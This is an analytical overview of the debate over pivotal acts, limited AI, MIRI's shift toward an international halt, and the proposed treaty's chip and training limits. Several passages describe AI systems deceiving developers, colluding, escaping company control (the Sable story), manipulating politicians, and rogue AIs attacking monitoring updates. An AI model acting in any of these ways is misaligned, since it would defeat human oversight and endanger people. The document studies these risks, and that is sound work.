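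A process avoids the need for a dangerous AI only if people or weak AIs can do its hardest essential part. Suppose that, on the invented scale used earlier, the lethal level L is 50 and imposing the immune system on an unwilling world takes a level 75 AI. If governments cooperate, people can pass the laws and install the emitters themselves, and they might need AI only to find security flaws (level 40) and detect rogue agents (level 45). U is then 45, and a passively safe AI is enough. But if detecting rogue agents takes a level 60 AI, dividing the work among fifty countries doesn't help.

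### Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's replies

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the immune system sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten the world's software to make it unhackable. He also asked who would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen burning all GPUs as his example to be frank about how scary such measures are.

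A commenter described the dispute using the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider politically acceptable. On this reading, Critch hoped for a process that stays inside the window, and Yudkowsky replied that the immune system example falls outside it. Perhaps every workable plan does. Yudkowsky's reply is a fair criticism of the example, but a measure can be politically unthinkable without requiring a lethal AI. His reply is relevant to U only where it concerns work that people can't do themselves.

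A commenter who had worked on secure hardware and software disputed the technical part. People can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack remotely, by giving them very few inputs and no way to run outside code. A monitor for rogue AI is harder to protect because it has to read whatever the AI sends. The commenter proposed that the monitoring computers send only fixed-format alerts, and that people review each alert before anyone acts on it.

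The detector's own mistakes might then matter more than hacking. If it checked a billion devices a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, reviewers would face 1,000 false alarms daily. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more rogue agents. Another commenter said that the detector's makers would have to keep updating it as AI changed, and that a rogue AI could attack the updates. Nobody in the discussion established how capable the detector's AI would need to be.

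Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, welcomed pivotal processes as an option but objected to stigmatising pivotal acts. He thought something local and act-like would probably be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting GPUs. He also worried that plans with many steps and participants would make flaws harder to notice and slow down the most careful projects. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning to build one, unless a pivotal act or process finished first.

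Bensinger argues that a policy can make one project less likely to cause a disaster without making disaster less likely overall. His example is the US drug regulator's restriction of COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but, in his view, allowed much more harm from the lack of testing. Likewise, a company that renounces pivotal acts may cause no disaster itself but still leave everyone exposed to one caused by the next company.

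One critic replied that talk of pivotal acts leads people to ignore small changes that add up, such as a programme with a good chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it won over a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, about 33% of the original group would still be careless after five years and about 11% after ten. That would be a great improvement if the danger depends on how most developers behave, but it would mainly delay the catastrophe if one careless developer is enough to kill everyone.

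The critic put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same figure for the chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a process. Neither derived the number from a model, so the figures show little more than how much the two disagreed.

### Eight researchers at DeepMind

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team assessed Yudkowsky's arguments, anonymously and not on behalf of the company. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports that they largely accepted several of his reasons to expect alignment to be difficult. For example, they mostly agreed that training on a score doesn't produce an AI that pursues that score, and that corrigibility conflicts with the pursuit of goals. They were much less willing to accept his account of what a useful AI would have to do.

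| Yudkowsky's point | The team's response | An objection from the team |
|---|---|---|
| 4: The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Split | Western AI companies could cooperate, which might be enough or buy time |
| 5: Building a weak AI isn't enough | Split | Narrow AI could help people cooperate |
| 6: Somebody must perform a pivotal act | Broad disagreement | People could end the danger gradually, by a strategy they understand |
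| 7: There are no pivotal weak acts | Split | A technical solution may not need a highly general agent |
| 9: A useful AI must be able to kill everyone | Split | People could end the danger by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI |
| 30: People can't check a pivotal plan | Split | Checking is easier than producing |

The team thought that somebody has to end the period in which an unaligned AGI could destroy the world, but rejected the assumption that a few people would do it in a single unilateral move. One respondent thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment faster than other research. This respondent also expected most of the world to support a ban on the most ambitious systems, since more limited ones could still provide great wealth.

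Several respondents agreed with point 7 only on a condition. One accepted it if a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", and another if the act must prevent any other AGI from coming into existence. The second condition comes from the team's summary of the point. Yudkowsky uses similar words, but he also describes the aim as preventing any other AGI from destroying the world, which is less demanding. If researchers found a cheap alignment method and every developer adopted it, other AGIs would exist but would not destroy the world. Someone can therefore agree that no weak AI could prevent all other AGIs from being built, but still think that one could help humanity survive them.

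*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, makes the same complaint, that the term leads readers to overestimate how powerful an AI must be to contribute. It argues that demonstrating a danger to policymakers takes different skills from burning all GPUs.

The splits on the other points are probably related. One respondent accepted point 5 assuming that point 4 is true, and another accepted point 9 provided that point 5 is true. Someone who thinks that governments or companies can cooperate has a reason to reject all three. These disagreements with Yudkowsky may therefore be largely a single disagreement about politics.

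The survey has other limits. Some respondents rated the original points and others rated one- or two-sentence summaries, although all had read the list before. They gave each point a single rating that covered both whether it was true and how much it added to the risk. Respondents often accepted a statement but doubted its implications, and in many of these cases they answered "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". Eight people from one company's safety team are too few to represent the field.

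### What the team thought would decide the matter

The team listed questions behind their sharpest disagreements. The first is how powerful a system or plan has to be to save the world, which is the question of where U lies. Another is whether cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work. The list also includes whether abilities will increase smoothly, whether developers will know how capable their models are, how much more an aligned AGI will cost than an unaligned one, and how hard it will be to avoid building AIs that pursue outcomes by any available means.

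They also asked whether AI will become useful for alignment or cooperation before or after it becomes skilled at deception. The order could matter even while an AI is too weak to kill anyone. Suppose U is 40 and L is 50. If skilled deception appears at 47, AI between 40 and 47 can help developers and is poor at misleading them. If it appears at 35, every useful AI may be able to mislead them, so a passively safe AI with bad goals could hand over subtly wrong research. People might then rely on that research when they build an AI that could kill people.

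Victoria Krakovna, who ran the survey, returned to these questions more than a year later. She thought that models' skill at deception had so far lagged a little behind their usefulness for alignment, but warned that this could change. Her evidence included models that wrote tests and criticisms of other models' work, and experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The best language models also seemed to her to have surprisingly little tendency to pursue outcomes by any means, given their capabilities. Both observations favour Christiano's ordering, but they date from when models mostly answered requests, before agents that carry out long tasks became common.

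Krakovna was less sure that developers would know how capable their models were. Researchers had begun to design concrete tests of dangerous abilities, but it was not yet clear how well the tests measured them. She hadn't repeated the survey, but she guessed that the team's opinions had stayed about the same or moved slightly further from Yudkowsky's. No other group seemed to have run its own survey. She had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, because many more people now publicly acknowledged the risks and work on governing AGI had advanced.

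## From aligning one powerful AI to halting development, 2022 to mid-2025

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that somebody would have to align a very powerful AI and use it to stop everyone else from developing one. By mid-2025 he and MIRI wanted governments to stop all such development, including by anyone who planned to use the AI that way. They still thought limited AI could not save the world, but they no longer hoped to save it with powerful AI.

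### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, two months before "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". According to Kraus, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Because of the date, many readers wondered whether he was joking. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was real. MIRI had not given up, and its researchers were not all as pessimistic. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

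Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Doubling the odds earns one bit of dignity, whether that raises the chance of survival from 50% to 67% or from 0.1% to 0.2%. He chose this measure because work that slightly raises a tiny probability can otherwise feel pointless.

He also warned against justifying a plan's hopeful assumption by saying "we're all dead anyway" if it is false. People who do this rarely stop at one assumption. A plan that needs three, each with a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, applies to less than 1% of possible futures. He preferred work that would help people take advantage of good luck they couldn't predict.

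The post keeps the difficulty premise and the premise that somebody will build a lethal AI, but Yudkowsky proposes no pivotal act and no other plan that he expects to work. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts his pessimism for the sake of argument but objects that his framing is demotivating.

### A worldwide shutdown

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He thought it could easily take 30 years to learn how to build a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone. He said that hearing OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do the alignment work should be enough to make any sensible person panic.

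He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. The limit would fall as training methods improved. For example, if the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to keep AI from becoming more capable.

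He wrote that the members should be willing to destroy a large cluster in a country outside the agreement by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers thought he was recommending nuclear strikes. He replied in an addendum that he meant conventional strikes, which the members should be willing to carry out even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He acknowledged that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for attacking a country that hadn't signed.

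Yudkowsky would have liked to exempt one kind of AI from the ban: AI trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where it could talk or plan. He would have dropped the exception if it complicated the ban at all. The exception shows that he thought a limited AI could be safe and do good work in biology, but that this wouldn't stop anyone from building a lethal one.

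### Had Yudkowsky changed his mind about governments?

"AGI Ruin" argued that somebody had to perform a pivotal act because the world would not simply stop building AGI. A year later Yudkowsky was asking the world to stop, and he wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters. This would achieve much the same result as his standard example of a pivotal act, burning all GPUs, but governments would use inspectors and air forces instead of a superintelligence.

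The two positions are more consistent than they look. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that even several major governments couldn't stop AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. In 2022 he acknowledged that a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would remove the deadline. In 2023 he proposed that governments meet almost exactly these conditions. He did not predict that they would, and in the addendum he called the shutdown an "ultimate last resort" and said he still expected everyone to die.

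MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 explains the change most clearly (MIRI, 2024). Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, because an international halt was so obviously difficult. It had since become more pessimistic about alignment and more hopeful about persuading people. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". MIRI can therefore consistently favour policy work while expecting it to fail.

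But the new proposal weakens the old argument against limited AI, which depended on a rival soon building something lethal. If governments can stop the rival for 30 years, an AI that only helps researchers has 30 years to be useful. Governments that agreed to track every GPU could also use AI to help with monitoring, an idea Yudkowsky dismissed when Ngo suggested it in 2021.

Yudkowsky has a separate reason for not letting developers go right up to the lethal level. In TIME he says that nobody can calculate in advance what happens at which level, and that a company might cross a critical line without noticing. On the invented scale used earlier, a rule that allows AI up to 49 is safe if the lethal level is 50, but not if it is 45. This supports a wide safety margin, but it doesn't show that every AI below the margin would be useless.

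### Bensinger's restatement

In April 2023, Bensinger restated the case as ten basic reasons to expect disaster from AI that can do science and engineering at least as well as people. He expects such AI to overtake people quickly, partly because humans do astrophysics with brains that evolution never selected for astrophysics.

He thinks the danger lies in plans themselves, not in anything peculiar to agents. If someone chose a plan at random from all those that would successfully produce fast whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer), he thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Most plans that succeed at something so hard would involve gathering resources and removing threats, and very few would happen to leave people alone.

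This would be true of plans chosen at random, but nobody chooses plans that way. Bensinger therefore also needs to claim that current training methods produce something closer to a random successful plan than to a plan made by very clever humans. He argues that an AI can imitate people without thinking like them, just as a person can predict clouds without being a cloud. This shows that an inhuman planner is possible, but it is weak evidence that training will usually produce one.

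Bensinger keeps the requirement that an AI be powerful enough for "at least one task that saves the world" and constrained enough to be much less dangerous. He adds that software usually fails in ways its makers didn't expect, especially when they are racing competitors. He lists the world's failure to take the problem seriously as one of his ten reasons, but says that people can change this. He would be optimistic if AGI were 200 years away. He and Yudkowsky both think the strongest argument for a halt is that it would provide time.

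### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the organisation worked on alignment. A research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020, in Soares's words. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, though it continued some research. MIRI (2024) said in its April newsletter that it now wanted governments to stop frontier AI long enough to find "some realistic path forward".

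If governments were not ready for a ban, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Even an unsuccessful campaign might prepare governments to act after a serious but survivable AI disaster.

MIRI's new hope came from the public's response. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader began by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI also credits the release of ChatGPT with helping to change what people were willing to discuss.

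That last point counts against MIRI's own view of limited AI. ChatGPT was far too weak to kill everyone, yet by MIRI's account it helped make an international halt more likely. Ngo and Christiano had both suggested that weaker AI might help by showing people the danger. ChatGPT is an example of a passively safe AI contributing to the political change that MIRI now considers the best hope, though it did not perform a pivotal act. Its overall effect may still have been bad, because its success also encouraged companies to build stronger systems.

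Some people close to MIRI thought it was giving up on research too soon. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, argued in a published dissent that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter said alignment might look hopeless until somebody found the right concepts, just as physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein's theory made it unnecessary.

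This is a good reason to fund more people with unusual ideas, but breakthroughs of that kind can't be scheduled. In late 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when they expected AGI, and the median answer was nine years. Anyone who accepts that estimate can support both the research and a halt that would give it more time to succeed.

### "The Problem"

MIRI wrote *The Problem* as an introduction for newcomers, independently of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It published the piece on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, a month before the book came out. *The Problem* argues that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligence will pursue goals, that those goals will be the wrong ones, that this will be lethal, and that governments can still prevent it.

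The largest change from "AGI Ruin" is in what counts as a useful AI. In 2022 it was one that could stop every rival. In *The Problem*, it is mostly one that can finish long and difficult tasks, which is what customers want. The danger comes from the persistence such tasks require. Developers can't find and remove a separate part that causes the danger, because behavior that looks like power-seeking in one setting would look like "good hustle" in another.

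This version of the argument doesn't need a pivotal act, and more readers will recognise the AI it describes. It also supports a weaker conclusion, because an AI that can run a company's accounts for a month needs some persistence but may still be far too weak to kill anyone. If "useful" means commercially useful, it doesn't follow that any AI capable enough to be useful is also capable enough to be lethal.

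The objection to passively safe AI also changed. In 2022 it was that such an AI couldn't protect anyone. Now it is mainly that developers can't learn enough from it, because many alignment problems don't appear until AI is more capable. MIRI had made this point before, but it matters more once the proposal is to halt development, because it explains why developers shouldn't just continue carefully.

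MIRI's 90% estimate assumes that governments don't respond aggressively, and it doesn't include the chance that they will. Someone who accepts that estimate and sees a 20% chance of a successful halt should put the overall risk at about 72%. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a sympathetic response, strongly agrees that an off switch should come first but expresses some doubts about a long halt.

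### "Back off and augment"

Regulators would find it hard to tell when superintelligence had become safe to build and a halt could end. Soares suggested that researchers should meanwhile pursue whole-brain emulation or other ways of making people more intelligent. MIRI says this carries much less risk and that success would be easier to recognise. Soares and Yudkowsky think humans at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt to align a superintelligence.

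In a LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky summarized his message to humanity as "back off and augment", not stop and then solve alignment with a clever theory. When someone asked how the augmented people would solve it, he answered that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He wanted people who were much better at judging when they were wrong, because they would not be able to learn from a failed first critical try.

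The plan resembles Arbital's example of the fifty scanned researchers, but people would develop the technology themselves over a much longer time while governments stopped anyone from building dangerous AI.

People made clever enough to align a superintelligence might also be clever enough to take over the world. One commenter asked why anyone afraid of intelligent machines would be comfortable with people who had IQs above 300 and still wanted status. Another answered that humans already care about each other to some extent, and would probably continue to unless their brains were changed radically. On this view, augmented humans would have dangerous abilities but be much easier to align than AI. That is plausible for modest improvements but less so for extreme ones, which the plan may require.

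The plan also needs the halt to last long enough for the biology to work. Yudkowsky didn't give a date, and he declined to share his own guesses about alignment, saying that anyone who still needed his hints should "augment harder". Commenters objected that most physicists couldn't have invented quantum mechanics but did useful work once somebody explained it to them.

### How much control training gives

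AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made the main technical criticism of this period. They argued that training gives developers far more control over an AI than evolution had over humans, so human evolution is poor evidence that an AI will end up with goals its developers didn't want.

Evolution and training do work very differently. Evolution could only favour some genes over others, according to how many descendants people left. It couldn't correct a particular thought in a child's brain. Training can adjust every number in a network after each batch of examples. For each number w, the computer calculates the slope of the error, which is how fast the error rises as w increases, and replaces w with w − η × slope, where η is a small step size. If w is 0.8, the slope is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the new value is 0.75. Developers also choose the examples, and Kraus later added that their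 companies have to satisfy customers and obey the law.

MIRI briefly answers this kind of objection in *The Problem*. It grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but says that both find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them. It also says that developers can train only on behaviour they can observe, and that an AI can give the right answers in an ethics test without having the values those answers express.

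If the cleaning robot described earlier never has a chance to cover its camera during training, the slopes can't favour a clean room over a clean picture, however precisely the computer adjusts each number. Pope and Belrose's point still matters, because developers who think of the problem can add trials in which the robot can cover its camera, whereas evolution could not foresee contraception and prepare people for it.

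Greater control therefore weakens the evolution analogy as evidence for the difficulty premise, particularly for mistakes that developers can imagine and test for. It helps less with an AI that can tell a test from a real opportunity, because that AI could have the wrong goal and still pass every test. Neither argument shows how often training would produce such an AI.

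## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the 2025 version of the case

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, for a much broader audience than the readers of LessWrong. A *Book Review* on LessWrong spells out a condition that the title omits. Their claim is about a superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques, under anything like present conditions.

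### The argument of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that engineers failed at crafting AI "but eventually succeeded in growing it". Developers can look at every number in a trained network and still not know what it will do, much as a biologist can read a person's whole genome without learning whether that person is kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a recent example on the book's website, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. Elon Musk wanted Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, to seek the truth. After xAI told it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, and then complained that the problem was in the model itself. This is good evidence that a company can fail to get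 the behaviour it asks for. But a system that only imitates text could have produced the same words, so the episode isn't evidence that Grok had a lasting goal of its own.

The book next argues that training will produce goals nobody chose. A mature superintelligence's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours, however people train it. The main support for this claim is still the analogy with evolution. The book also argues that a simple goal would be lethal even if developers managed to instil it. In its example, if Musk did build a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else, it would have better uses for the world's resources than keeping people happy and free, because people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

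The book then argues that a superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that is much better than any human at almost every problem of prediction or steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular result. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a response that quotes this definition, points out that the book seems to use "any human" and "humanity collectively" interchangeably.

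The difference matters because Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, instead defines a superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. By that definition, every superintelligence is at or above the lethal level L. An AI could meet the book's definition but not the treaty's if it were far cleverer than any one person but faced billions of people with capable AIs defending them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer on the book's website that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude with each other, which may be true but is a prediction about AIs nobody has built yet.

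Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment has to work the first time, which is the "first critical try" argument from 2022. They don't expect humanity to muddle through, because early errors wouldn't leave survivors. They have added evidence about how companies behave before that point. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that companies would not give agency to systems as hard to control as current ones, or connect such systems to the internet and let them do whatever they want. By 2025 companies were advertising an age of agents. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with LeCun that such systems are hard to steer, and they take his failed prediction as a reason not to rely on developers' caution.

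### Sable

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI called Sable. Engineers at the company Galvanic leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new "parallel scaling" technique that greatly increases its abilities. Sable gradually escapes the company's control and eventually kills everyone.

The story shows how the steps of the argument could fit together. Galvanic's engineers have grown a mind whose goals they didn't choose, and they find out too late to correct it. But the story isn't evidence that this would happen, and it depends heavily on Sable's sudden jump in ability. If Sable had improved slowly, the engineers would have had more time to notice what it was doing.

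Yudkowsky and Soares describe the start of a slower route in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*. Companies let AIs read email, browse the web and run code because this makes money, and soon there are too many interactions for people to monitor. This route doesn't need a jump, and it may be harder to stop because each step is profitable. It also gives people more chances to learn from AIs that misuse their access before any AI can kill everyone.

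### Having AI solve alignment

The book addresses limited AI most directly in Chapter 11. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Superalignment, OpenAI's former programme for having AI do alignment research, and divide the idea into a weak and a strong version.

In the weak version of the proposal to use AI for alignment, AI only helps people understand whether another AI is aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a relatively unintelligent AI could help with interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. But they say that learning to read some of an AI's mind is not a plan for aligning it, just as learning what goes on inside atoms is not a plan for a reactor that doesn't melt down. In the strong version, AI does all the alignment work. They reply that people "can't trust an AI like that" until they have solved alignment.

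This is the 2022 argument with a different task: weak AI is now said to be useless because it can't solve alignment, rather than because it can't stop a careless rival. *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, a MIRI paper, argues more precisely that such tasks require a certain level of general ability and goal-directedness, and that an AI at this level could cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned.

The comparison with a reactor supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw. Knowledge of atoms wasn't enough to build a safe reactor, but nobody could have built one without it, so a weak AI that supplies the equivalent knowledge makes a real contribution. Their two versions also leave out an AI that does a great deal of the research but not all of it. Leike and Carlsmith put most of their hope in that middle range. To rule it out, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that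 human researchers with such assistants would still fail.

Their second argument, from the website, is that people can't tell a correct solution to alignment from a wrong one. A real attempt at a solution usually requires a much better understanding of intelligence, and scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. An AI able to do better would also be clever enough to deceive. Even if developers catch it offering flawed plans, they can't make it stop. They can only reject each plan until it produces one in which they see no flaw.

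This is a problem even if the AI is honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it writes 1,000 plans, of which 10 would work. Reviewers approve all 10 and mistakenly approve 5% of the other 990. Only about one in six of the roughly 60 approved plans would work. A second panel with the same error rate would raise that share to about four in five if its mistakes were independent of the first panel's. If both panels made the same mistakes, the share would stay at one in six.

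Yudkowsky and Soares think the field has shown no ability to identify good plans even now, when humans write every plan, nobody is trying to trick anyone and reviewers have years to think. That should also make readers somewhat less sure of Yudkowsky and Soares's own judgments about plans. But refusing a dangerous plan takes much less confidence than risking everyone's life on it, so the uncertainty still favours caution.

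They also imagine a company whose young AI tells its operators that it will betray them once it is more capable. The staff blame "AI alarmists" for contaminating the training data and train the AI to stop saying such things, which practically teaches it to deceive them. This is a guess about how companies would behave, and it gives a reason to distrust a careless company's research programme. A careful company could investigate the warning instead.

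### An AI that only talks

On the website, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* gives a longer answer to people who want to use powerful AI only for harmless-looking tasks. Years ago, senior people in AI suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that a very persuasive AI could, just by talking, convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects on ethical grounds to using an AI to persuade politicians, and also denies that talking is a narrow task. Politicians would be wary of an AI with a reputation for convincing anyone of anything. To succeed anyway, it would have to predict many possible reactions and find the few sentences that led to the result it wanted. An AI that could model people this well could use the same abilities on other problems, including how to escape its operators. If good arguments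 are enough to persuade politicians, people can make those arguments themselves.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that allowing an AI to speak to only one person, Alice, makes it no safer if its purpose is to produce miraculous technology. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, so the AI can act in the physical world through her.

The argument about persuasion is strong against superhuman manipulation. It also revises Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that getting unwilling governments to cooperate would take something like mind control. He and Soares now recommend talking to lawmakers honestly, and report that people in Washington have repeatedly been more receptive than the two expected. If honest conversation can persuade governments, the demonstrations with weaker AI that Ngo and Christiano suggested could probably help too.

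Yudkowsky and Soares return to theorem proving as an example of a task that really is narrow. They ask what theorem an AI could prove that would keep the next AI from getting hold of a biological laboratory. Some people reply that governments could ban every AI except theorem provers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might work, but say the safety would then come entirely from the ban. The AI also couldn't prove "I am safe to use", because that isn't a mathematical statement. Anyone who could turn it into one would already understand intelligence well enough to design a safe AI without the proof.

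### The exception for narrow AI

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to ban all AI. Their draft treaty would let an international agency approve exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. These exceptions could protect a protein-folding system like AlphaFold, which can't plan or hold a conversation. In 2023, Yudkowsky wanted to exempt biological AI from his proposed ban, but only if the exemption didn't complicate the ban.

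On the website they use Deep Blue to explain why they think such systems won't save the world. Computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s without transforming the economy, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a large economic change. They think ChatGPT's generality made the difference, and that an AI able to reshape the world on its own would probably have to be more general still. They also say they have found no plan that is both narrow and effective, and they suspect this isn't a coincidence.

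The exception is consistent with the 2022 claim that no passively safe AI could stop other people from building a lethal one, since AlphaFold can't do that. But it counts against the broader idea that very useful AI has to be dangerous. AlphaFold didn't need to pursue a long-term goal to solve a problem that scientists had failed to solve for decades.

ChatGPT fits the book's argument less well, because it is general and influential but in 2025 was still far too weak to kill everyone. An AI may need some generality to be widely useful, but the useful level U could still be above or below L.

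The exception matters more during an international halt, when a useful AI no longer has to hold back every rival. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to move forward by making people more intelligent. This is partly a problem in biology, where narrow AI has already done well, so a passively safe AI could contribute to humanity's survival under their plan, even though it couldn't carry out the plan alone.

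### Three versions compared

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how the debate has changed. They say that about fifteen years ago they answered proposals for boxing with the example of the buried AI, which is useless because it is isolated, however clever it is. *AGI Ruin* instead argues that a passively safe AI is useless because it is weak.

| | 2012 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limited AI lacks | Safety: a powerful AI that only gives advice still needs alignment | Power: an AI too weak to be dangerous can't stop the next project | A weak AI can't solve alignment, and people can't trust a strong one to do it |
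| What people must do | Have specialists work out how to make powerful AI safe, as a tool or an agent | Align a very powerful AI and use it for a pivotal act | Stop developing more powerful AI, everywhere and for a long time |
| Role of coordination | Very little in the reply to Karnofsky | It fails, so there is a deadline | It is the main hope |
| Evidence | AIXI, search algorithms and thought experiments | AlphaZero, human evolution and the failed search for a pivotal weak act | Evolution again, misbehaving chatbots and the conduct of AI companies |

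The new evidence of 2025 is mostly about alignment and how careful companies are. Yudkowsky and Soares still base their claim that no weak AI could protect the world mainly on the argument from generality and on not having found a counterexample.

### A halt and a limit on chips

*Resources for Chapter 13* calls for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time", with no veto for AI companies. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* explains that the ban isn't meant to be permanent, which would probably require draconian control over what people think and do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

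The book suggests that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, a limit that is its best-known figure. People could still own larger clusters, but inspectors would have to know how they were used.

The draft treaty on the website doubles the limit to the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that companies use to train AI. The authors say that eight was clearly safe and that 16 is probably still safe for some time. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and some university labs but hardly any individuals.

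The treaty would also limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance notice, and the agency could monitor or pause them. The treaty would ban larger runs, as well as further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ operations. Exceptions would need a two-thirds vote of the agency's council.

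The limit on unmonitored chips makes the training limits slow to reach. One H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Real training is slower, which would give inspectors more time to find a hidden project.

The limits are also very strict. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, over ten times the level at which the treaty would ban training, and it did not kill anyone. The authors want a wide margin because better training methods can produce a more capable AI from the same number of operations. For the same reason, the treaty would restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and let the agency change the limits. The authors describe their numbers as best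 guesses that need further study.

### Enforcement

Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit into declared facilities. Inspectors could monitor these with cameras and power measurements, and chips whose use they couldn't verify would have to be switched off. The commentary *Article V Chip Consolidation* says that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. If the treaty's agency suspected a hidden site, its council could vote for an inspection, and the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

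Under the treaty, a government with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It could then sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, even in a country that had never signed. This is close to what Yudkowsky proposed in TIME in 2023, but the treaty adds that force must be a last resort and proportionate to the threat.

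MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a more developed version in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It keeps the same limits on chips and training but begins with the United States and China, with other countries joining later. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says it explicitly permits narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. A country could withdraw after giving twelve months' notice, and during that time the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

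Both governments would have to agree on decisions, including whether to inspect a suspected site. In the website's draft, a majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection. Requiring both to agree may make the agreement easier for them to sign, but it seems to let either government block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still watch the other through its intelligence services and act on what they found.

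MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then share information about their most powerful systems and tell each other in advance about major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways of verifying them.

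The agreement would let people keep using current AI applications that are safe. MIRI wants researchers to spend part of the time gained studying how to design superhuman minds safely, and they could presumably use today's AIs for that work.

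## How the press and public figures received the book

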